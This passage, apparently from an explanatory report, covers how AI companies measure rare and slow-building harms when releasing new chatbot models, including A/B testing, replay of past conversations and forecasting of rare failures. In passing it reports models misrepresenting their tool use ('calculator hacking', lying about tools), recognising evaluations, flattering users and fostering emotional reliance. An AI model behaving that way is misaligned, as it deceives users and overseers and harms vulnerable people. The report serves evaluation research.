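Random assignment gives both groups the same past behaviour on average, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. The best θ is the covariance between past behaviour and the result, divided by the variance of past behaviour. With this θ, the variance of the result falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two (*Zero to Hero*, 2021). *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) cites a variance reduction of over 45% for searches per user, using each user's searches in the week before the test. The reduction is large because people who search a lot one week usually search a lot the next.

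Rare failures are much harder to predict. Suppose a failure affects 0.07% of users each week, and 7% of those who had it last week have it again this week, which is 100 times the average rate. The correlation between the two weeks is then about 0.07, so CUPED reduces the variance by less than 0.5%. Even a risk score that placed 70% of all failures among 2% of users would reduce the variance by only 1.7%.

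CUPED is more useful for a persistent problem. If half the affected users were affected again the following week, the variance would fall by about a quarter. But *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no earlier data, or only data unrelated to the outcome, so CUPED doesn't help them. One common version of CUPED can also make estimates less precise. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that it more than tripled the standard errors in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, compared with no adjustment.

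Another option is to analyse only high-risk conversations. Suppose a filter that costs little to run picks out 2% of users, and all the failures occur among them. The company then runs the more expensive grader only on those users, which cuts the amount of grading by 98% and prevents false flags among the rest. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the number of users the company must enrol per group falls from 77,000 to about 36,000. With a perfect grader, it falls only from 34,000 to 32,000, because the filter doesn't add any failures. If the filter misses some failures, the company has fewer to count than it would without the filter.

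The filter must use only information from before the new model's first response. If it selected conversations in which the user mentions self-harm at any point, and the new model were better at getting people to talk about it, the treatment group's high-risk set would include people who would not have mentioned self-harm to the old model. The high-risk sets in the treatment and control groups would not be comparable.

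To observe more failures, the company can make high-risk users a larger share of the participants. With 10,000 users per group, it would expect seven failures in the control group if the users were ordinary and 350 if they were high-risk. Only about 630 high-risk users per group would be needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate.

Concentrating a test of an unproven model on vulnerable people is no more dangerous than running an ordinary test of equal power. An ordinary test with 32,000 users per group would include about 630 high-risk users, so both tests expose about the same number of vulnerable people and cause about the same number of failures. However, the concentrated test may require the company to identify vulnerable users in advance, which raises privacy problems.

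Zhang and colleagues warn that standard variance formulas can produce too many false positives when a company selects a subset of users and then randomises within it. The company must also reweight the result to estimate the effect on all users.

### Replaying conversations before release

Replay avoids exposing any users to the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation, which the company announced in June 2026. It has five steps:

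1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined.
4. Fix a grader for each known type of failure, and use the share of responses it flags as a forecast of the live rate.
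5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning the reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 types of failure, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about the use of tools. Some were very rare. For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 live responses for self-harm, compared with 322 for fabricated facts.

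The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It later revised them because it had improved the simulation, but no one on the team had looked at the live results by then. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. That seems accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a 20% rise.

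The simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. This comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where that test had recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model, and the paper counts a prediction of no change as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the older test got seven.

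Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each failure rate stays the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. However, nobody can tell before release which categories these will be, so a company that relied on the simulation would gain accuracy in those categories but lose it in the rest.

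The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast. The simulation also underestimated how often responses encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, forecasting 10.6 per 100,000 against a live rate of 32.1.

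To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. Any gap between the rate in this replay and the live rate must come from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared this replay with one on openings from the previous model's conversations, which isolates the effect of changes in what users write. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will write.

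Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. An agent that edits files or sends requests can't safely repeat its actions on live systems, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A grading model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

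Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

The researchers also followed weekly failure rates while the same model stayed in use. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI changed system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) during these periods, so users weren't the only cause of the variation. This variation is another reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons, and it suggests that replay should use the most recent conversations available.

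Outsiders can't see those conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) draws on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. In the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Some misses were much larger, though 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were roughly 37 times larger for failures connected with agents and tools, which is unsurprising because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. WildChat is therefore a useful rough check on ordinary chat for outsiders, but a poor check on agents.

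### What replaying one response leaves out

In a replayed conversation, the user never sees the new model's response, so they never reply to it and the replay has to stop after that response.

The new model also starts from a conversation that the old model shaped. As an invented example, suppose the new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of confirming a user's delusion with each response in an ordinary conversation. After it does so once, the user becomes more insistent, and the chance rises to one in two for every later response. If the old model never confirmed delusions, the replayed conversations are all ordinary, and replay gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. In live conversations of 20 responses, the average rate per response would be almost six times as high.

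OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments, which is some evidence that the problem is small for the failures it tracked. But a simulated user can adapt only in ways the simulator reproduces, and it can't show whether a real person would come back the next day, confide more or stop calling friends. People may also start using a more capable model for new purposes, which wouldn't appear in last month's conversations.

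An A/B test does capture these reactions, at least within the experiment window. It seems best to use both methods, with replay to catch bad responses before anyone sees them and a live test to find out what people do next.

### Failures too rare for ordinary replay

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.4 study sampled about 700,000 live conversations to check its forecasts, and a sample of that size would contain only three or four failures at that rate. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 5,000 of them daily.

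Failures that nobody has thought to look for must be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search will find any new type of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. To be confident of getting ten cases, they need a failure rate that produces about 20 on average, or about 1 in 35,000. Their evidence that the search works comes from one fairly common failure, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which it found in retrospect.

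A company can find rarer failures by replaying a larger share of high-risk conversations and correcting for this when it estimates the total. Suppose 100 million conversations would produce 100 failures, 90 of them in the riskiest 1%. If the company replays a million conversations at random, it should expect one failure. If it replays half of the riskiest million and 500,000 of the others, it should expect about 45. To estimate the total, it counts each failure from the high-risk set twice, because it sampled half of that set, and each failure from the rest 198 times, because it sampled one in 198 of those.

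This method gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate can be misleading. About 95% of the time, the company will find no failures among the low-risk conversations and will estimate about 90 failures in total. The rest of the time it will usually find one, which will add 198 to the estimate. The method works well if the risk score is good, but a new model may fail in kinds of conversations where the old one never did.

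Dobi and colleagues have used this kind of sampling at Pinterest every day for over a year. They select posts in proportion to views and a risk score, and add a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection. Without that constant, the estimate would leave out any violation that the risk score missed completely. The method suits replay because, unlike a live test, replay can concentrate on dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk.

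A different approach is to extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. A model's responses vary, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in the small set and use the highest values to predict the highest value in the larger set.

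Their method relies on a pattern in these extreme values. If p is the elicitation probability, they define a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the share S of prompts that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. They predict the worst score among n prompts by finding the score at which S equals 1/n.

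For example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 at 1 in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the test prompts almost never did.

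The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Forecasts that are off by a factor of ten would be useless for choosing between two similar models, but a company may still be able to use them to tell that a failure it has never seen is likely to appear after release.

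The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test set contains, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. The experiments also extended only to about a thousand times the size of the test set, and going from a typical evaluation to billions of live messages is a much larger step. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because sampling enough complete responses would have taken too much compute.

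*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a model gives harmful responses by sampling from a version deliberately made less safe. It weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

Testing a few prompts is not enough, because in the same experiments harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers could still predict the worst case among unseen prompts, but those prompts were other paraphrases of the same few hundred requests, so the task was easier than predicting what the public will write.

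The unsafe version requires access to the model's weights. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses the model's internals, and is designed to estimate precise probabilities of individual rare events instead of making forecasts for a whole deployment. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers usually don't.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from the model's responses alone, by breaking the event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long response, for instance, the method finds the prompts that produced the longest tenth of responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least that long, takes the longest tenth again, and so on. Four such steps reach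 an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues prompted models with strings of tokens generated from random numbers, not messages from real users. They say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a failure will happen after release.

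## Why short experiments miss slow effects

A live test measures how people react to a new model only while the test runs. Some reactions fade after a few days, and others take months to build up. After a week of testing, a company may not know whether the reactions it measured will fade or grow.

### Why effects change over time

People often respond to a change because it is new. Microsoft once tested a version of its MSN homepage in which a button that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that clicks on the button rose by 28%, which would normally count as a success. But clicks on the button next to it also rose, by 27%, and the difference in clicks on the Mail button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people kept clicking the Mail button because it no longer did what they expected,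 and may have tried the one next to it to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early.

A novelty effect fades as users get used to a change, but it doesn't always disappear. When Pinterest tested badges, which alert people that something new is waiting for them, daily use initially rose by 7%. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect later shrank to 2.5%, in a test that ran for more than a year. The early estimate had the right sign but was almost three times the later one.

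The opposite pattern is slow adoption, or a primacy effect. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a website whose new navigation slows down experienced visitors until they learn it. Someone who has spent a year working out how to phrase requests for one chatbot model may have the same trouble with its successor.

Many apparent trends are noise. In a 21-day test of two identical versions, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains the final result in 95% of such tests. As data accumulate, the estimate moves back towards zero, so after a negative first day a product team may think that users are warming to the change. Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, who report making this mistake several times, conclude that most suspected novelty and primacy effects are not real.

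Users also learn from experience what a product is good for. People who see a lot of bad advertisements may stop looking at advertisements, including the good ones. Similarly, people may stop asking a chatbot about tax after it gives them several wrong answers, or stop checking its answers after several right ones. These habits can continue after the version that caused them has been replaced.

Some outcomes arrive late even when the cause is immediate. A person who follows bad tax advice today may not receive the penalty until next year. If subscribers to a service decide every 30 days whether to renew, a seven-day test covers the renewal date of fewer than a quarter of them. In such cases, the company can sometimes give people the new version for only a week and keep recording what happens to them afterwards.

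A short experiment misses most of the harm when the risk grows with exposure. Suppose a model causes a serious problem for 1 user in 100,000 in the first week of use, 2 in 100,000 in the second week, and so on. After 26 weeks it will have harmed 351 people in every 100,000, but a one-week test could have observed only one of them. If the company multiplied the first week's rate by 26, it would forecast 26 cases, which is 13.5 times too low. To measure such a harm directly, the company has to keep people on the new model for months.

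A short test also overrepresents frequent users. Suppose half of a chatbot's users open it every day and the other half open it once a month on average. A seven-day test will include all the daily users but only about 21% of the occasional ones, so daily users will make up 83% of the users in the test. If the occasional users turn to the chatbot mainly in a crisis, the test will provide little evidence about them.

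A new version can also change the mix of users. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, illustrates this with a theoretical model in which people are more likely to leave a service if its recommendations are poor. At the start, three-quarters of users get recommendations with a quality of 0.75, and the rest get 0.25. A new algorithm raises quality to 0.44 for the badly served group and lowers it to 0.70 for everyone else. In a short test, the average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637, and fewer people leave. But the well-served users, who are the majority, now leave a little faster in every period. Average quality eventually settles at 0.611, with 3.5% fewer users than before. Ma chose these numbers to show that the problem is possible, and the model can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

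Finally, a change can also affect the control group. If a company retrains its models on conversations and ratings from all its users, and people in the treatment group reward flattery, the control group's model will also become more flattering. The measured difference between the groups will then shrink, even though the harm has spread. Sigerson and colleagues warn that keeping the two groups' data separate may not solve the problem, since the algorithm in the test may then differ from the one people get after launch.

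A model may also harm people other than the person using it. If a new model makes it easier to write convincing fake reviews, the people who read those reviews could be in the treatment group, the control group or neither. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar gap in long experiments with social media feeds, which measured the effects on viewers but not on their friends or on the people who produce the content. A larger or longer test would not fix this, because it would still compare people by which model they were given rather than by whether they were exposed to the harm. Sometimes the company can instead randomise whole schools or workplaces, which keeps more of the effect within each group.

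### How much of a slow effect a short test captures

Sigerson and colleagues report a rough estimate of how slowly effects can build up. On social media, a change to the way a platform ranks content takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of people who use the platform each day. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially with a half-life of h days, then after t days it is:

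effect = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

If an effect covers half the remaining distance to its final size every 30 days, it reaches 15% of that size by day 7, 28% by day 14, and 90% by about day 100.

The number of users required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. With equally noisy data, detecting the part of the effect that exists on day 7 therefore takes 1/0.149², or about 45, times as many users as detecting the full effect. If 50,000 users per group were enough for the full effect, the company would need 2.2 million per group on day 7. On day 14 it would need 13 times as many users as for the full effect.

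Companies usually average their results over the whole experiment window, including the first days, when the effect has barely begun, so the effect they measure is even smaller. The average is 8% of the final effect over seven days and 15% over 14 days.

The table shows how much the half-life matters.

| Half-life | Share of final effect on day 7 | On day 14 | On day 90 | Users needed on day 7, relative to the full effect |
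|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 75% | almost 100% | 4 times |
| 1 month | 15% | 28% | 88% | 45 times |
| 6 months | 2.7% | 5.2% | 29% | 1,400 times |

The one-month figure is a rough one for feeds, and dependence on a chatbot could develop faster or slower. But the arithmetic applies to any effect that builds up in this way. Suppose that a new model will eventually double the rate of a failure that affects 1 user in 10,000. Detecting the doubling takes 235,000 users per group. If the rise has the same one-month half-life, then on day 7 the failure rate is only 15% higher than before, and detecting that takes about 7.6 million. (This is 32 times as many rather than 45, because a smaller rise also means less variation in the treatment group.)

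There is good evidence that effects on use can keep growing well beyond two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that ranked posts mostly by date instead of by predicted interest. Time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on average over three months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months.

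A change can also have an immediate effect and a slow effect in opposite directions. Suppose that sending more notifications raises daily use by 0.5% straight away, because people tap on them. It also annoys people, and the annoyance eventually lowers use by 1.5%, with a half-life of a month. The total effect after t days, in percent, is:

0.5 − 1.5 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

On day 14 the effect is still positive, at 0.09%. It reaches zero on about day 18 and eventually settles at −1%. A two-week test would therefore get the sign of the long-term effect wrong, even with unlimited users.

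### How Google measured what users had learned

Running a test for longer doesn't by itself show what users have learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether seeing too many advertisements, or bad ones, made people less willing to click on advertisements in future. They called this ads blindness. (The opposite, where good advertisements make people more willing to click, is ads sightedness.)

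If Google shows one group more advertisements for three months, the difference in clicks has two parts. One is the immediate effect of having more advertisements on the page, and the other is any change in people's habits. The learned part is often much smaller. The immediate part also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and even small variations can hide the learning. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to remove these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment:

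1. Before the test, both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. During the test, one group gets the new version, usually for about three months.
3. Immediately afterwards, both groups get the same version again.

In the last step, both groups see the same version, so any difference between them must come from what they experienced earlier. Suppose people in the treatment group are 5% less likely to click on an advertisement at the end of the test, and still 2% less likely once both groups are back on the same version. The remaining 2% is the learned effect, and the other 3 points came from the page itself.

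This design gives no result until the treatment ends. Google solved this by comparing users already accustomed to the treatment with users new to it while the test was still running. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the simplest form, which needs three random groups and two periods. One group stays on the old version throughout, another gets the new version throughout, and the third switches from the old version to the new one for the second period. In that period, the second and third groups differ only in how long they have had the new version, so the difference in their results is the learned effect.

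Google also drew a new cohort each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old version, so the researchers could follow the learning as it happened. They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, and each time people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

The findings led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both the business and users. Their full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes ads blindness and sightedness to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on. A short test would have favoured more advertisements, because the extra revenue comes before ads blindness develops.

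An AI company could use this design to find out whether using a more agreeable model for months makes people too trusting. After the test, it would put both groups on the same model and compare how often they accept a wrong answer. It would also have to control for saved memories and old conversations, because a model that can draw on them may keep responding differently to the two groups, and that difference would look like something the users had learned.

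The company would need to measure quickly, because habits can fade. Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking the groups after a 47-day test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The difference in how often people searched persisted after the test ended but seemed to disappear in about the third week. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour hadn't fully recovered three months later.

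The design raises an ethical problem when the suspected effect is a harm, because the treatment group is exposed to it for months. It also measures only what users learn. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users can't show how a change affects advertisers.

### Cases where the effect changed sign

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) is the most thorough published account of a reversal. It describes a 47-day test on 2.2 million Bing users in early 2011. Bing deliberately made search worse for the treatment group by using an older, weaker ranking algorithm. For the query "yahoo email", for instance, the first result was no longer Yahoo's email service.

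Searches per session rose by over 2% on the first day, because people had to rephrase their queries. The number of search sessions per user also rose for the first three days. It then gradually fell, but the drop wasn't statistically significant until almost two weeks into the test. Over the whole experiment, people in the treatment group used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days than the control group.

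That is a small average effect, partly because many people never noticed a difference. The researchers therefore looked at about 5,000 users in each group whose first badly affected query came after the third week. In the treatment group, these people made about 5% fewer visits in the first few days after that query, and up to 20% fewer later on. They also shifted towards easier queries. The share of their queries that just looked for a known website, such as Facebook, was at times 40% higher than in the control group. This shift was stronger among people who had seen more than two bad sets of results than among those who had seen one or two, which suggests that the damage accumulated. However, that comparison wasn't randomised, and people who search more will get more bad results.

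An accidental experiment at Bing gave an even more misleading result. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug made search results very poor, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more useful by comparison.

The opposite happened at YouTube when it began to rank trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Three weeks later, people were spending 0.5% less time watching. By three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a holdback group that still had the old ranking. Facebook saw a similar reversal over two years in a group of users for whom it had switched off some quality filters.

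Facebook also tested sending people far fewer notifications. Use fell at first, but the company kept the experiment going for a year because it suspected that happier users would eventually come back more often. Analytics at Meta reports in *Notifications* (2022) that use slowly recovered until the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the control group. The post gives no percentages for the recovery, so it's hard to tell how large the final gain was.

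In all these cases, the immediate effect on use was almost automatic. People search again if the first search fails, and they open an app when it sends a notification. The slow effect came from people changing their minds about whether the product was worth using.

### How common are reversals?

Companies publish surprising results more readily than dull ones, so a list of reversals is weak evidence of how often they happen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) provide more systematic evidence in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They took 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions, and compared the conclusions Netflix would have reached after 14 days with those it would have reached after 63. For the early conclusions they used a surrogate, in this case a prediction of a metric's two-month average from the same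 metric in the first two weeks.

The early method's conclusions matched the two-month conclusions about 95% of the time, and it would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly worse at two months. However, about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant difference" would have been right 79% of the time. The early method identified only 65% of the versions that were significantly better at two months. If it were equally good at identifying significant harm, it would miss about a third of those cases.

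Two months is also fairly short. For an effect with a half-life of one month, the Netflix measure, which averages all 63 days, would capture only 47% of the final effect. The measure also includes the 14 days that the early method used, which guarantees some agreement between the two. These results therefore show that two weeks of data usually predict the two-month result well, but they don't show how well two weeks would predict the effect after a year.

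Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for experiments in which novelty or slow adoption had turned a significant effect in one direction into a significant effect in the other, and found none. More often, significant effects grew in their original direction. They conclude that extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks has little value, which seems right. For safety, however, the tests that look harmless after two weeks matter most.

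Microsoft's definition of a reversal is also strict. It would exclude the change in sessions per user in the degraded search test, because the early rise was not statistically significant. But a product team watching the first three days could easily have thought the worse algorithm was doing well.

The workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' report reached a similar view. Participants discussed and revised propositions that the organisers had drafted from published evidence and their own experience. Most did not think reversals were a common problem, and they agreed that the published literature probably overstates how often reversals happen because they are more interesting. They thought effects changed in size much more often. They disagreed about how often a novelty effect would change a decision, although one platform ignores the first few days of data to be safe.

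This is well-informed opinion, since these companies run far more tests than they publish. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long tests are expensive, so companies reserve them for important changes. They also usually stop a test early if its result is very good or very bad, so nobody finds out what the effect would have been a year later.

The participants also said that reversals are more likely with three kinds of change: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and price changes. A new chatbot model mostly changes the quality of content, so it seems reasonable to expect reversals more often when a company replaces a model, even if they are rare across all A/B tests.

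### Does evidence about engagement carry over to harm?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns engagement, or how much people use a product. An early rise in engagement reverses when people notice that the product has become worse and start to leave. Bing's users could tell that their searches were failing, but someone whose chatbot agrees with everything they say may never notice a problem, so their engagement may not fall.

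Suppose a new model makes some people emotionally dependent on it. They would probably use it more after two weeks, and more still after two months. The two results would agree, and a company that judged the model by engagement would count the harm as a success both times. Netflix's 95% agreement is therefore weak evidence that short experiments catch harms of this kind. It shows that early engagement usually predicts later engagement, not that engagement is good for people.

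Well-being is hard to measure directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how often people say they have had particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be small, or they may be slow and the surveys noisy.

A large effect on a few people could also disappear in the average. If a model lowered the well-being of 1 user in 1,000 by one standard deviation, the average would fall by a thousandth of a standard deviation. Detecting this would take about 16 million survey responses per group. A company has a better chance of finding such an effect if it asks about specific experiences, such as whether people have cancelled plans with friends to talk to the chatbot, and if it looks separately at the users most at risk.

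### What trials of chatbots have found after several weeks

Academic researchers can study questions that companies usually don't, and some of their trials have followed people for longer than a typical A/B test. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 21-day trial in which people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. They took part on an average of 6.6 days a week. The trial had 183 participants, according to a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

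The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. The chatbot group had a stronger desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14, but there was no difference on day 21. If the trial had lasted two weeks, the researchers would have seen this effect but not its disappearance. The effect may also have been a false positive, since they compared several outcomes on several days. In a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

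The trial was too small to rule out a harmful effect on loneliness, including a fairly serious one that builds up slowly. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. If the effect built up with a half-life of one month, 38% of the final effect would be present on day 21, so the trial could have reliably detected only a final effect of more than one standard deviation, which would be very large.

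OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, published in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily.

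People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day but did not otherwise assign the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, but it does resemble a company's choice between two versions.

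An effect with a one-month half-life would be just under half complete at four weeks. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether people's friendships weaken over a year, or what happens when someone who has relied on a chatbot for months loses access to it. Participants also knew they were in a study with an end date, which may have made it harder to become attached.

Surveys can cover habits that have lasted longer than any of these trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, at two points in time. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less contact with other people. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because people whose friendships are already fading may be more likely to keep talking to a chatbot. The researchers also changed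 their main question between the two surveys. The first asked people for their single primary use and the second asked them to rate each of four uses, so the answers are not strictly comparable. A year-long randomised trial would give better evidence if enough people stayed in it and kept to the version they were given.

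## Estimating a long-term effect from a short test

A company that can't wait a year for a result can try to predict it from the first week or two. This requires a surrogate, a short-term measurement used to estimate the effect on a long-term outcome.

A surrogate has to predict how a change to the model will affect the long-term outcome, which is harder than predicting what users will do. For example, people who thank a chatbot may be more likely to renew their subscriptions, but changing the chatbot to elicit more thanks would probably not increase renewals.

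### Multiplying by a conversion factor

The simplest surrogate is the short-term effect on the same outcome, multiplied by a conversion factor from past long experiments. If the effect on daily use after six months has typically been twice the effect after two weeks, the company doubles its two-week result.

An experiment at the music service Pandora shows how large the conversion factor can be. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month test in which Pandora varied the number of advertisements heard by almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups had different numbers of breaks per hour and advertisements per break, and the group with the most heard 84% more advertisements per hour than the group with the fewest. At first, 1% more advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02%. The effect grew for over a year, settled after 12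 to 15 months, and ended at 0.07%. The result of a one-month test would therefore have had to be multiplied by at least three to match the long-term effect.

Suppose Pandora tests a new kind of advertisement for a month, and listening falls by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points (invented figures). Multiplying by a factor of three gives an estimated long-run fall of 1.5%. If the company treats the factor as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.1%. If the factor has a standard error of 1, the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 2.6%.

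Each outcome needs its own factor. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

Multiplying a short-term estimate by a positive conversion factor never changes its sign, so the result can't show when the long-term effect runs in the opposite direction. The conversion also doesn't help detect an effect that the short test missed, because it scales up the noise as much as the effect.

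Even so, the industry experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that this simple surrogate is often hard to beat. Netflix's 95% agreement between two-week and two-month conclusions is part of the evidence. The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They also listed exceptions, including infrequent events such as travel bookings, outcomes with no obvious short-term version, and radical changes to a product. Many of the harms that worry chatbot companies fall under these exceptions. For example, mental health crises are infrequent, and losing touch with friends has no obvious short-term version.

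### The surrogate index

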